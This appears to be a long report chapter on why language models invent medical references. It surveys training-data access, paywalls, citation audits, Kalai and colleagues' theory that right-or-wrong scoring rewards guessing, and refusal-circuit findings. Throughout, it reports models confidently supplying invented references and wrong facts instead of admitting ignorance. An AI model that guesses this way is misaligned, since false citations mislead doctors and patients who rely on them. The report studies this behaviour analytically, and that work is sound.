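A common explanation for invented medical references is that models cannot read the papers they need. Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Citation Accuracy Challenges Posed by Large Language Models*, argue that most models cannot reach subscription databases and rely solely on open-access sources. Their reference for this is a 2019 study of journal visibility, which predates ChatGPT by three years. *Reflections on the Potential and Risks of AI for Scientific Article Writing* similarly argues that developers cannot train on most scientific articles because these are copyrighted and not free online. Its evidence includes ChatGPT's own description of its training data. That description is unreliable, and in any case it listed "licensed data" among the sources. Copyright is also not the same as a paywall, since most open-access articles are copyrighted too, but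 their licences let others reuse them.

### Four ways a source can be missing

A source can be missing in four different ways, and each should lead to a different error.

| Situation | What the model has to work with | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The paper appeared after training ended | Nothing about the paper, but often a lot about its subject | An invented title, or an older paper with a recent year |
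| The paper's record was never in the training data | Nothing about the paper, whatever its age | An invented title, or a better-known paper in its place |
| The record and abstract were in the training data, but not the full text | The title, authors, journal and main result | A correct reference beside a false claim about details that only the full text gives |
| A website blocks the text when the model searches | Whatever the search can reach, such as an abstract or another article | A missing paper, a secondary source or an unsupported citation |

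The haloperidol trial that ChatGPT replaced with an invented one in early 2023 was published after the model was trained. A study in a small national journal that PubMed does not index may never have been in the training data. Retraining the model on more recent text solves the problem for the trial, but not for the journal study unless the developer also adds new sources.

Paywalls mostly leave the model with a paper's record but not its full text. Suppose the abstract of a paywalled trial reports that a drug prevented strokes, but only the full text reports how many patients had kidney damage. A model trained on the abstract could cite the trial correctly for strokes, but if a doctor asks about kidney damage, it may cite the same trial with an invented figure. That would be an unsupported citation rather than a fabricated reference. Paywalls could cause invented titles only if the missing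 full text weakened the model's memory of the record itself.

### Medical text available for training

The developers of the leading commercial models do not publish lists of their training documents, so outsiders can say what medical text is available, but rarely what a given model learned from.

PubMed is the most direct source of references. The National Library of Medicine lets anyone download PubMed records in bulk. The records include the title, authors, journal, date and PMID of both open and paywalled articles. Most records of research articles also include the abstract, though the publisher may hold its copyright.

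PubMed Central, the library's archive of full articles, is free to read, but only part of it is licensed for reuse, and some of those licences exclude commercial use. The reusable part is still large. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, sampled 10% of the archive's papers from 2020 to 2025 and extracted 19.2 million references from 374,807 papers, about 51 per paper. Open articles cite paywalled ones, so their reference lists repeat the titles, authors and journals of papers whose full text a developer may not be able to obtain.

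Publishers also sell access to their articles. Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced such an agreement with Microsoft in May 2024. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, returned no hallucinated citations in one comparison and has reportedly trained on collections of medical literature. However, *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* suggests that it may use those collections' search features instead of generating references from memory, so its result does not show that training on licensed text improves recall.

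Court records document another source, shadow libraries, which are websites that distribute pirated books and articles. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal judge found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. The finding does not show whether any model was trained on pirated journal articles.

#### Websites that block crawlers

Much of the remaining training text comes from the open web, where a site can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what models lose when developers respect these requests. They removed every site that barred AI crawlers as of January 2025 from a large collection of educational web pages, which cut the training text by 8%. The sites that lost the most pages mainly covered news, science and technology,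 and health.

The team then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on each version. Average scores on ten general tests were almost the same, 42.5% with the blocked sites and 42.8% without them. To study medicine, the team continued training a model originally trained without blocked sites, with or without blocked medical sites added. In the longer of two training runs, adding these sites raised the score on questions drawn from biomedical papers from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In the shorter run, the score on biomedical questions fell by 0.4 points and the score on claims rose by 0.6. Crawler blocks may therefore slightly reduce a small model's medical knowledge, but neither test required the model to give references.

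Blocking a site does not remove its text from the web. In the full collection, 0.702% of documents shared a long passage with the medical news site medicalxpress.com. After Fan and colleagues removed the blocked sites, 0.637% still did, because the same text appeared on other sites.

### Free records of paywalled papers

The main problem with the paywall explanation is that PubMed provides every part of a reference for free, even when the article itself is paywalled. Rao and Callison-Burch used PubMed to collect the correct details of their test papers. Their main tool returned valid records for only about half of the medical papers, which they attribute to paywalls, but PubMed supplied details for 148 of the 250. If a model's training data included the PubMed record, a paywall on the full text cannot by itself explain an invented title.

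One copy of a record may not be enough for a model to recall it. Smith and colleagues found that models recall more about topics with a larger literature. People can copy, quote and discuss an open article more easily than a paywalled one. *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025) also found that open-access papers received about 17% more citations in a regression that adjusted for publication year, number of authors and journal impact factor.

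A 17% difference in citations would barely affect recall, however. Niimi's result for GPT-4.1, a gain of about 0.20 in similarity to the true record for ten times the citations, implies that 17% more citations would add only

0.20 × log₁₀(1.17) ≈ 0.014

If open access greatly improves recall, most of the improvement must come from something other than extra citations, such as archived copies of the article and discussion of it on news sites, blogs and patient forums.

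### An audit of ten models

Naser's audit provides the most detailed evidence on open access and invented references. It tested ten models without search on 101 topics in biomedicine, climate science, structural engineering and artificial intelligence. The biomedical topics included gene editing, liquid biopsy for early cancer detection and surveillance of antibiotic resistance. Naser instructed each model to list at least eight papers and cite only those it was confident existed.

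A program compared the resulting 69,557 citations with Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another scholarly index. It scored each match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on the authors and the year. Naser counted citations that scored 80 or more as confirmed and the rest as hallucinated. By this rule, 40,529 citations were confirmed and the other 41.7% failed.

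Many of the failures were real papers cited with wrong details. More than half of the failures scored between 65 and 79, and when another model searched the web for 75 references in that range, it found that 71 were real. Counting every reference in that range as real lowers the overall failure rate from 41.7% to 17.4%.

Failure rates were 26.6% for artificial intelligence, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate science and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser points out that structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, while artificial intelligence researchers post many free preprints. This fits the paywall explanation, but people also discuss artificial intelligence far more online, so the difference could come from repetition alone.

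Open-access works made up between 77.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 91.8% (GPT-5-mini) of the confirmed citations. Naser gives a baseline of 50% to 55% for the published literature as a whole. Models with lower failure rates generally had higher open-access shares.

#### Recent and seminal papers

Naser asked ten models for the most important and influential papers on a topic and, in a separate prompt, for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. All ten did worse on recent work. Overall, 74.1% of citations failed when the prompt asked for recent advances, compared with 55.0% when it asked for influential papers.

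These two figures cannot cover all 69,557 citations, because the overall rate of 41.7% is lower than both. The total must include other citations that failed less often.

They probably came from a third kind of prompt, which supplied a list of candidate papers and told the model to pick five. The number of responses fits this explanation. Naser collected 15,150 responses, of which 3,030 came from prompts that did not ask for references. The two requests for papers from memory, repeated three times for each topic and model, would account for

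101 topics × 2 requests × 3 repetitions × 10 models = 6,060 responses

The other 6,060 would be the responses to the supplied lists. With five papers each, they could contribute up to 30,300 citations, nearly all to real papers.

The 74.1% and 55.0% would then be failure rates for recall from memory only, but Naser does not identify the subset, and the reported chi-squared statistic does not fit this reading. The statistic, 917.6, implies about 23,000 citations if the two groups were equal in size, but excluding the supplied-list citations would leave about 39,000. The direction of the difference is more certain than either percentage because it was the same for every model.

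The supplied lists may also have affected the open-access shares. If the confirmed citations include papers chosen from a list, the shares partly reflect which papers were on the lists. This could matter most for GPT-5-mini, which gave only 3,555 citations, because five choices from each of its 606 lists would make 3,030.

#### Open access among confirmed citations

Even without this problem, the open-access shares would be only suggestive, because they exclude invented references, which are neither open nor paywalled. The shares therefore don't measure how often a model invents a title when the paper it needs is behind a paywall.

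They also need the right baseline. If *R* is how much likelier a model is to name an open paper than a paywalled one, then

*R* = (open ÷ paywalled among confirmed citations) / (open ÷ paywalled among papers the model might name)

For DeepSeek-V3.1, 85.8% of confirmed citations were open. With a baseline of 55%, *R* is (85.8 ÷ 14.2) / (55 ÷ 45), or about 4.9. If the baseline is instead limited to papers famous enough for a model to name, and 80% of those are open, *R* falls to about 1.5.

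The 55% baseline covers the whole literature, while models mostly name highly cited papers. The median confirmed paper had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with field medians of 50 to 100. Open access also varies with field and publication date. A fair baseline would be the open-access share among papers of similar citation count, field and age, which Naser does not report.

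A smaller medical study, *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, found no such excess. The researchers checked 162 references from a chat tool based on GPT-4 and could verify only 60, of which 35 (58%) were open access. With so few references, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 71%, which includes the 50% to 55% baseline but not the lowest share in Naser's audit.

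### Recall of articles in open and subscription journals

In *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, Thelwall tested whether ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small model from 2024, remembered specific papers. He gave it the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles published in 2021 and asked it to guess each one's journal, year and first author's institution without a search. The table shows the results for eight journals.

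| Journal | Access | Median citations | Correct journal | Correct institution | Correct year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Review B | Subscription | 9 | 41.7% | 1.8% | 20.1% |
| Energies | Open | 9 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 23.4% |
| Frontiers in Psychology | Open | 10 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 29.3% |
| PLoS One | Open | 10 | 3.5% | 9.7% | 31.2% |
| IEEE Access | Open | 12 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 24.4% |
| ACS Applied Materials and Interfaces | Subscription | 28 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 17.6% |
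| Chemical Engineering Journal | Subscription | 45 | 6.2% | 1.9% | 11.9% |
| Nature Communications | Open | 46 | 18.4% | 4.1% | 26.1% |

The model named the right journal twelve times as often for articles from *Physical Review B* as for those from *PLoS One*, even though *PLoS One* is open access and the two journals' articles had almost the same median number of citations. This suggests that open access alone is not enough for a model to remember where an article appeared. *Physical Review B* covers a narrow part of physics, so its name is easier to guess from an abstract, and many physics papers are also free as preprints.

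In the other two columns, institution and year, the model did better for all five open-access journals than for any of the three subscription journals. The differences are mostly small, and subject could explain them, since all three subscription journals cover physics, chemistry or materials.

Citation counts had a clearer effect on how often the model named the right journal, which rose from 2.7% for uncited articles to 32.6% for the year's most cited ones. The gain was smaller for institutions, from 6.7% to 13.6%. Thelwall suggests this is because reference lists repeat the journal's name but not the author's institution. The difference supports the idea that models learn references from repetition, including in lists that cite paywalled papers.

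### A matched test

No published study appears to have compared open and paywalled medical papers with similar citation counts and dates. Hybrid journals would suit such a test because they publish both kinds. Researchers could pair each open article with a paywalled one of the same type, from the same journal and year, that had a similar citation count when the model's training ended. Both articles should have a PubMed record and abstract, and the paywalled one should have no free copy elsewhere.

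The researchers would then describe each article's main finding without giving its title and ask a model without search for the reference. Because the correct reference is known, they could count correct, misdescribed and fabricated references, as well as refusals, separately for open and paywalled articles. Matching should shrink the gap between the two groups if paywalls matter only because people mention open papers more often, but a gap should remain if training on the full text itself helps the model recall the reference.

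Matching papers on citations could hide part of the effect of open access, because open access may bring a paper more citations, which may in turn improve recall. Researchers would need to report results matched only on journal and date, alongside results also matched on citations. Authors who pay for open access may also have larger grants or more publicity, which would be hard to match.

Researchers could avoid these problems by training small models on the PubMed records of a set of papers and adding the full text of a random half. Random selection would make the two halves similar in fame, field and age, so any difference in how often the models invent titles would have to come from the full text.

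### Papers published after training

A model without search cannot recall a paper published after its training data ended. Naser's gap between recent and seminal work does not measure this effect alone, because the requests for papers from 2020 to 2025 include several years covered by the training data. A 2021 paper, for example, may have been in the data but had little time to gather citations.

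Web search has so far only partly removed the disadvantage of recent papers. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test of three models with web search, 92.7% of fields were correct for highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, 82.0% for little-cited papers from 2015 to 2025, and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. On the newest papers, Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of fields right, GPT-5 56.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.7%, so accuracy depends heavily on the search system.

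The training cutoff alone cannot explain the lower accuracy on recent papers. GPT-5's knowledge ends in October 2024, before any of these papers appeared, yet its accuracy on artificial intelligence papers fell from 59.7% for those from 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the drop to delays in adding the newest papers to search indexes.

Most of the errors in this test were omissions. Across all the papers, the models left out 10.1% of fields and invented 1.8%. However, each prompt named a real paper, so the test gave the models little occasion to make up a title.

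### Text blocked during a search

Paywalls affect searching much more clearly than they affect memory. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) looked for 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. They used two coding agents, AI programs that can operate a computer and its web browser. Each agent ran the same prompt twice, once without subscriptions and once after a researcher had logged in to a university library.

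| Agent | Found without login | Found with login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42 of 102 | 82 of 102 |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 15 of 102 | 79 of 102 |

Most of the gain came from journals on the publisher Wiley's site, but subscriptions were not the only barrier. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, yet its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and without the login the agent found none of the society's 11 articles. The site did not block Codex, which found eight. Some older articles in the journal *Weather* exist online only as scanned images, so a search cannot match words inside them.

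Without the login, Codex reported 42 articles and Claude Code 15, all of them among the 102, so blocked access led the agents to miss articles but not to invent any. The prompt may have helped prevent inventions by requiring evidence that the phrase appeared in each article. Doctors rarely set such a condition, so an ordinary question might produce more inventions. The study also differs from a medical search because it covers weather research, whereas PubMed provides free abstracts of medical articles even where publishers block the full text.

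In *Peer-reviewed by human experts* (2025), Morrone, Hortobágyi and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. In April 2025 they had Gemini's Deep Research tool write a review of cross-education, in which training one limb also strengthens the other. The expert reviewers found that it cited mostly open-access journals and left out influential studies from subscription journals. It also credited a finding about signals between the two halves of the brain to a later secondary source instead of the original experiment, so a doctor who followed the reference would find a real paper but not the original evidence.

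Morrone and colleagues blame paywalls for these omissions, but they did not repeat the search with library access. Paywalls cannot explain every error they found, because the tool used an uncorrected early version of one paper even though the final version was free to read.

Some search tools also cite sources that are not open access. In the surgical study *Trust, truth and transparency*, only Gemini 2.5 Flash gave references that were all open access. So Zhang and Zhao's claim that models rely solely on open-access sources is too broad, at least for tools like these.

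### Training models not to copy

Copyright could also affect references to sources that were in the training data. Developers may train models not to reproduce copyrighted passages word for word. Because a correct reference is an exact string of names, words and numbers, this training might make a model change a title or an author list that it would otherwise reproduce correctly.

Fan and colleagues list several methods that limit copying. Output filters block text that matches a protected source, and unlearning tries to remove particular material from a trained model. Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the model's weights, so the model cannot learn a long passage in full. It can leave out the same tokens each time a passage recurs. If those tokens were digits of a PMID, repetition would no longer help the model learn the number.

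If these training methods cause errors in references, the errors should mostly be altered details of well-known papers, since a model cannot copy a reference it never learned. None of the studies of invented references has compared a model before and after such training.

The nearest evidence comes from Fan and colleagues' experiment with *New York Times* articles. A model trained without the blocked sites copied slightly less of the newspaper's text. Its longest exact match averaged 21.3 units of text, compared with 23.1 for the model trained on everything. It answered 27.5% of 1,000 questions about the articles correctly, and the other model answered 28.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fan and colleagues removed text from the training data but did not train the model to avoid copying, so their result does not test this explanation.

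## Why a model supplies a reference when it could decline

A model that remembers little about a paper can say that it cannot give a reliable reference, but most models rarely do. In May 2025, researchers asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles and placed the degree at Harvard and MIT instead of Carnegie Mellon. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", from 2001.

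The example comes from a 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. *Nature* published a later version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations*. They argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, produces errors even if the text contains none. The tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing over declining to answer, so later training does not remove the errors.

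### Judging statements and generating them

The argument about pretraining starts from judging whether a statement is valid, which is easier than writing a valid one. To write only valid statements, a model would in effect have to make this judgement about everything it could write. If valid and invalid statements of some kind are impossible to tell apart, a model that writes such statements will get some wrong.

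To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues imagine an exam. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the training text, and half are plausible errors drawn at random. A language model can take the exam if it marks as valid every statement to which it gives a probability above a cutoff of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Its exam results then limit how accurately it can write:

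err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of exam items that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid").
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. An article has one correct PMID and millions of wrong ones, so for PMIDs this fraction is close to zero.
- δ compares the statements above the cutoff in two settings. It is the difference between their total probability in the model's output and their total probability in the training text.

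The bound takes only a few lines to derive. Let A be the set of statements above the cutoff, and p(A) their probability in the training text. The model misjudges the valid items outside A and the errors inside A, and each half of the exam counts equally, so

2 · err_iiv = (1 − p(A)) + (errors in A) / |E|

The model gives every error in A a probability above 1/|E|, so the last term is no larger than the probability that it generates one of them. The term 1 − p(A) differs by at most δ from the probability that the model generates something outside A. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to that probability, because each one outside A has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest is the probability of an error outside A. Adding these bounds gives 2 · err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the same bound rearranged.

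A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated when the predicted chances of rain match how often it rains. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a simple rescaling would improve the model's predictions if it gave the statements above the cutoff too much or too little probability overall. Later training can undo this. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers.

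Suppose a fact follows no pattern and never appeared in the training text. No classifier can do better than chance on it, so err_iiv is close to one half and the lower bound on err is close to one. A calibrated model that tries to state such a fact will almost always be wrong.

### Facts that appear once

How many such facts are there? Kalai and colleagues answer with a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the mentions in a sample are of articles that appear there only once, then roughly a fifth of further mentions will be of articles that the sample does not contain at all. This share is the singleton rate, *sr*. For arbitrary facts, the team proves that with a probability of at least 99%,

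err ≥ *sr* − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Apart from the correction terms, a model's error rate after pretraining is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The team also proves that a calibrated model can come very close to this rate, so the bound cannot be much improved.

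Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the training text pairs articles with their PMIDs 100 million times in total, and that 20 million articles are paired with their PMID only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. The term with *N* is about 1.5 percentage points and 2/|E| is negligible, so a calibrated model would give a wrong PMID at least 18.5% of the time.

The 20% is a share of mentions, not of articles. If the other 80 million pairings all concern two million famous papers, then 20 million of the 22 million articles, or 91%, appear only once. The error rate can still be as low as about 20% because the theorem assumes that users ask about articles as often as the training text mentions them, so most questions would concern famous papers. A doctor with a question about a rare condition is likely to need a little-cited paper, so the error rate on that doctor's questions could be far higher.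 The model may have memorised the articles it has seen once. The theorem uses them only to estimate how many questions will concern articles the model has never seen.

PMIDs fit the theorem's other assumptions fairly well. A PMID can be written in only one way, and its last digits are arbitrary. But the theorem assumes that every possible answer is equally likely, and an article's date rules out most PMIDs. Knowing the date hardly helps the model, since even with only 100,000 candidates left, 2/|E| would be 0.002%. The theorem also assumes error-free training text, but real text contains wrong PMIDs, which would make a model even less accurate. Titles fit the assumptions less well because they follow patterns, and a request for "a cohort study" may have many correct answers.

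Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory (2024) did not include "I don't know" answers or questions from users. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on it, points out that it also had no notion of truth separate from the training data. Under that theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, so a correct reference to a real paper could count as a hallucination.

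Invented references are not inevitable. A program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of its training text, which contains far more statements than refusals. Pretraining therefore makes a model less likely to decline, and later training has to teach it to do so.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

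Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a refusal scores the same as an error. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a one-in-a-million chance of giving the correct PMID scores better than declining. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, on which students never leave a question blank. A model that always guessed would outscore an otherwise identical one that declined when it lacked the answer.

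"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but judging by its grading instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. On right-or-wrong tests, a model also gains nothing by omitting a doubtful detail.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%. The older model answered slightly more questions correctly, 24% against 22%, so it would rank higher on a list that shows only accuracy. But it got 75% wrong, almost three times the newer model's 26%.

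### How sure a model should be

Subtracting points for errors changes the best strategy. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses *L* points and declining earns 0, the expected score for answering is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*). Solving for the penalty gives *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*), the form in the preprint. (The preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

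In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, the best model got every checked field right in 54.6% of its responses. The table shows what a model that is right that often would score per reference.

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 54.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | +0.55 |
| 1 | Above 50% | +0.09 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −0.82 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −3.54 |

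With a penalty of 1, supplying a reference is slightly better than declining. With a penalty of 3, declining is much better.

A model should decide whether to supply a reference based on its confidence in that reference, not its average confidence. Suppose it receives 100 requests, and has a 95% chance of being right on the half that concern famous trials and a 14.2% chance on the half that concern obscure ones. Its average chance is 54.6%. If a correct reference earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, answering everything would score about −82 and declining everything would score 0, but answering only the requests about famous trials would score +40. To answer selectively, the model needs some internal signal that separates the two groups, and its instructions have to specify the penalty for an error.

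Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that every test question state how confident the model must be to answer, for example by telling it to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. They want this change made to the main tests that developers already use, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside many accuracy tests. They would prefer penalties that reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user.

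### Four models with stated penalties

The *Nature* paper includes an experiment on this proposal, and its code notes, *Reproducing the experiments*, describe the design. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for an error. In one version, the prompt stated the scoring rule. In the other, it contained only the question, and the team scored the same answers under each of the four penalties. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. Comparing the two versions shows how stating the rule changes a model's default behavior.

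Rescoring alone can change a ranking. The next table applies the four penalties to the published SimpleQA results for OpenAI's two smaller models, which were not part of the experiment.

| Penalty for an error | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | −212 | −651 |

The newer model scores higher once errors carry any penalty. But even with a penalty of 1, it scores below 0, which is what a program that declines every question would get. Only 46% of its answers were right, so it should have declined more often.

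The experiment also tested a simple way to make a model decline. The software asks each question twice and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the two responses disagree. This suits questions with one short answer, such as the PMID of a named article, because two guesses will seldom match. It is less suitable for open requests, since a model asked twice for a trial of a common drug could name two different real trials, and the software would discard both.

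### When a familiar name overrides a refusal

Scoring explains why guessing might be worthwhile, but not what happens inside a model when it guesses. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They broke down the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features strengthened or suppressed one another.

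In this model, features that lead to a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress the refusal. The model answered basketball when researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. When they artificially activated the features that suppress refusal, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

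The same mechanism produced a false reference. The team asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote. The model apparently recognised Karpathy's name strongly enough to suppress the refusal, without recalling any of his work. When the team asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less familiar name and one of the study's authors, the model declined.

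This may happen in medicine too, since invented references often carry the names of established researchers. A question about a famous cardiologist's papers on a minor topic would combine a familiar name with unfamiliar papers. But doctors more often ask about a drug or a disease, and Lindsey and colleagues did not test whether a familiar drug name suppresses refusals in the same way. They also report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

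### How often models guess in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience*, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, subtracts points for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it to measure how much a model can recall and whether it declines questions it cannot answer correctly. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

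The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and health is one of its six fields. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

The denominator excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Applied to the SimpleQA results above, the same formula gives rates of 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

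In autumn 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported higher rates for OpenAI's newest models, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Yet only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered more questions correctly than Astra. Greater factual knowledge evidently does not make a model more likely to decline when it lacks the answer.

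The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share on the list, and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% incorrectly. That is a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly.

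| Per 100 questions (approximate) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong medical reference almost certainly does that much harm, at least when nobody checks it. But the test consists of short factual questions, not requests for references, and a model that declines to state a fact might still invent an article to support one.

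### The cost of declining

When a model refuses to answer, it withholds some answers that would have been right. If it declines to give references in which it has confidence *p*, it avoids (1 − *p*) / *p* wrong references for every right one it withholds. At 4% confidence, it avoids 24 wrong references for each right one, at 35% about two, and at 90% one for every nine right ones.

A model that declines only its wildest guesses loses almost no right answers, but as it becomes more cautious, it loses more of them for each error it avoids. Compared with o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only two fewer right ones. Carbon avoided only about two errors for every right answer it lost relative to Fable 5.1. These comparisons are rough because the models also differ in what they know. Gemini 4 Argon, which guesses least of all, can have answered at most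 about 48% of the questions correctly, because a higher percentage would have put its net score in the top three.

When a model declines to give a reference, a doctor who looks up every reference in PubMed loses little beyond a possible clue, since even a faulty reference might have a misworded title that leads to the real paper. A doctor who does not check is harmed more by an invented reference than by a refusal.

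A model can also decline to give part of a reference. If it is 95% likely to get the title right but only 10% likely to get the PMID right, the most useful answer gives the title and leaves the number for the doctor to look up. A test that accepts only complete references would give this answer no credit. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are too simple for such cases, and that models can also hedge, leave out details or ask a question.

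### Objections to the incentive account

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy on a right-or-wrong test, but they do not show that existing models guess for this reason. Developers do not necessarily train a model on the tests they use to compare it with others. OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but argues that accuracy rankings motivate developers to build models that guess. This is plausible, but testing it directly would require training copies of one model under different scoring rules and counting how often each declined to answer. Comparing finished models with and without a stated penalty shows how they respond to an instruction, not how training led them to guess.

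Incentives from public tests also cannot fully explain why current hallucination rates vary so widely. All the large developers face much the same tests, yet their models' rates run from 4% to more than 50%, so training methods and priorities within each company must matter a great deal. The range does support the claim that hallucinations are not inevitable, since at least one developer has brought guessing almost to zero on these questions.

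Scoring has also begun to change. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its main index, a weighted average of nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucinations on it counts for 5%. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 5 incorrectly, and declines 35. If it guesses on ten of those 35 and gets two right, its accuracy rises from 60% to 62%, but its hallucination rate rises from 12.5% to about 34%. Overall, the guesses lower its index score by about 0.9 points. An earlier version of the index already favoured caution to some extent, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed part of that model's high score to fewer hallucinations. If incentives matter as much as Kalai and colleagues believe, developers whose models guess often are now likely to reduce their hallucination rates, though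 5% of one index is a weak incentive.

In Anthropic's circuit study, Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned to decline by default, but it gave a false reference when a familiar name wrongly switched off the refusal. That looks more like an error in recognising what the model has learned than a strategy for earning points. The two explanations are compatible if training that rewards answers makes refusals easier to suppress, but neither team tested this.

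A model also has to act on its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), then 15 June, then 1 January, although the birthday is in autumn. The instruction was not enough to make the model decline. In the neurocritical care study, two of the three models also invented many references despite being instructed not to.

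OpenAI argues that small models can also recognise the limits of their knowledge, and gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, while a model that knows a little has to estimate whether it knows enough. Small models have not yet shown this advantage with medical references. Ministral 3B, the weakest model in the biomedical test, invented nearly all its references, although it could have declined.

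Some requests have no correct answer, so a model with better recall will still need to decline them. If a doctor asks for a randomised trial of a treatment that nobody has tested in one, every trial the model could name is either invented or irrelevant. Search can help show that no such trial exists, but a test that gives no credit for declining still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing convincing.

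## Searching for sources and checking references

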